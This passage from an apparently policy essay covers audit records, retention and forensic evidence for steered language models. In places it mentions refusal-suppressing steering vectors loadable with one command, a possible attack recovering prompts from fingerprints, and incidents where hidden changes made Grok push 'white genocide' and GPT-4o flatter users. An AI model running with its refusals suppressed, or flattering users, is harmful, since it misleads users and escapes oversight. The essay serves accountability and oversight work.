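A full log contains everything customers tell an assistant and any private documents it retrieves. Some business customers, such as hospitals and law firms, sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider deletes each prompt and reply after delivering the reply. A rule requiring every operator to keep full text would override those contracts and create large stores of sensitive material for thieves to target.

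The configuration record can still be kept under such a contract because it contains little personal information about customers. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a hospital's AI assistant that drafts notes after patient visits. Months after its launch, the safety office notices that recommended follow-ups are arriving late. Reviewers need to know which version was running, which templates and settings it used, how these changed, and how often clinicians accepted a draft with few edits. They could learn most of this without reading patients' notes.

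The customer can also keep the text while the operator keeps a hash of it. The customer's software would attach a long random value to the conversation, and the operator would hash the two together, store the hash and delete the rest. In a dispute, the customer would reveal the conversation and the random value, and anyone could hash them again and compare the result with the stored hash. Without the random value, someone who stole the hashes could hash likely questions and look for matches.

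This arrangement protects an honest customer who later needs to prove what the assistant wrote, but a customer who is the wrongdoer can delete the text. Anthropic's investigations of hacking and influence campaigns relied on reading prompts, and a strict zero-retention contract would have removed much of that evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let the provider keep conversations that its safety filters flag, for a limited time and with few people allowed to read them. The filters would probably miss the savings reply, so the customer's copy would still matter in that case.

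Fingerprints carry their own privacy risk. If the firm fingerprinted every prompt token, someone with the weights and the random grid behind the fingerprints could try to recover the prompt token by token, as SipIt does from full activations. Eight bytes can take far more values than there are tokens in a vocabulary, so the search might well succeed, though no one has yet demonstrated it. A fingerprint covering 32 tokens would make the search much harder. Until someone tests the attack on per-token fingerprints, operators should guard them as closely as the conversations themselves.

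Different records can have different retention periods. An operator could delete text after six months but keep configuration records and hashes for six years, the usual time limit for a contract claim in England. A customer who discovered the fraud after two years could then bring her own copy of the conversation, and the firm's records would show which configuration had produced it.

### Trade secrets, small firms and the lack of known cases

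Operators may regard their hidden instructions and vectors as trade secrets. Camargo proposes publishing only hashes, which would let authorised auditors check whether a system had changed between its safety evaluation and its use by customers. But a hash can't show whether a vector is harmful, so the auditor needs access to the file when there is a complaint. Confidentiality agreements already cover similar material in other audits. Operators should still keep the file, with access limited to protect their secrets.

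Small firms have a more practical complaint. Most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and most of those are at the lower end of that range, according to the European Union's reasons for the 2026 changes. The changes also simplified smaller companies' documentation duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the likely gaps at smaller firms. It also lists human oversight, where teams point to an organisational chart when they should be able to name the reviewer and describe when that person steps in.

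A budgeting firm with five employees should not have to design an audit system. The makers of serving software could build the configuration record into their programs and switch it on by default, and cloud companies could hold the hashes. The firm would then mainly have to leave the feature on, name someone to approve changes and respond to complaints. Ojewale and colleagues point out that no single organisation controls all of a language model's development, which is another reason to share the work along the supply chain.

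The outside check is harder to justify for a small firm because it requires scarce expertise and its error rates in detecting steering are unknown. A proportionate rule would require the full log and the configuration record from any business whose assistant advises the public on money, health or law, with exceptions for zero-retention contracts. It would require the outside check only for high-risk systems and the largest providers, and would begin with a trial.

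Opponents could also object to paying to detect something that no public investigation has found. Camargo acknowledges having no evidence that major providers secretly steer their models for political or commercial ends. Because firms do not record steering, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that secret steering doesn't happen, but it would be unfair to impose an expensive duty just because it might.

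The case for requiring a configuration record doesn't depend on that possibility. Other undisclosed changes to serving systems have caused public incidents, including the altered instruction that made Grok bring up "white genocide" and the training update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A dated record of changes would have helped outsiders investigate both. Once the record exists, adding fields for a vector's hash, layer and strength takes almost no extra work. The case for compulsory fingerprints is weaker and depends on tests that researchers have not yet run.

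### A person running open weights at home

None of these duties applies to someone who downloads a model and runs it at home. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. SB 53 covers developers of very large models, and the accord covers six companies. Ordinary criminal law still applies to what the person does with the output, but nobody has to keep a log.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and it requires providers to have reasonable safeguards where such misuse is foreseeable. According to its preamble, the safeguards should take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". It is debatable whether steering counts as a significant modification. Designing a vector that suppresses refusals takes skill, but free tools can load a finished one with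 a single command. The preamble also says that what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the model, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Investigators would have to rely on the person's devices. A seized computer may hold the weight file, which they can identify by comparing its hash with published ones. It may also hold vector files, steering scripts, command history, browser download records and copies of the output. Some chat programs save conversations and settings to disk. If the model is still running, the computer's memory may contain the active vector.

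Investigators who seize the machine can also do re-runs with the suspect's graphics card and software, which removes most of the rounding differences that complicate tests on other machines. If the suspect saved the prompt, the seed and the vector, a copy of the system might reproduce a harmful text word for word. That would be strong evidence that the text came from this set-up.

The suspect controlled all of these files, however, and could have deleted them, changed the clock or encrypted the disk, so a missing vector would prove nothing. Possessing one doesn't prove misuse either, because researchers and hobbyists build vectors, including ones that suppress refusals, for ordinary reasons.

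If the suspect rented a graphics card online instead, the rental company would have records that the suspect could not edit. These typically include the account, the payment, the network address, the type of machine and the times it started and stopped. Investigators could compare those times with when a harmful text appeared online. The records would not contain the prompts or the vector. Many companies also erase a rented disk soon after the rental ends, so investigators would have to ask quickly for any surviving copy. A stolen payment card or a borrowed account would create the same uncertainty as a stolen API key.

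Identifying which component caused the output usually matters less in these cases than in the savings case, because one person chose the prompt, the weights and the vector and is answerable whichever component produced the text. The vector may still be relevant to intent, since someone who trained one to write convincing advertisements for a fraudulent scheme could hardly claim that the model had made a mistake. It is often harder to connect a text found online with a particular computer, because investigators without a suspect have no device to seize.
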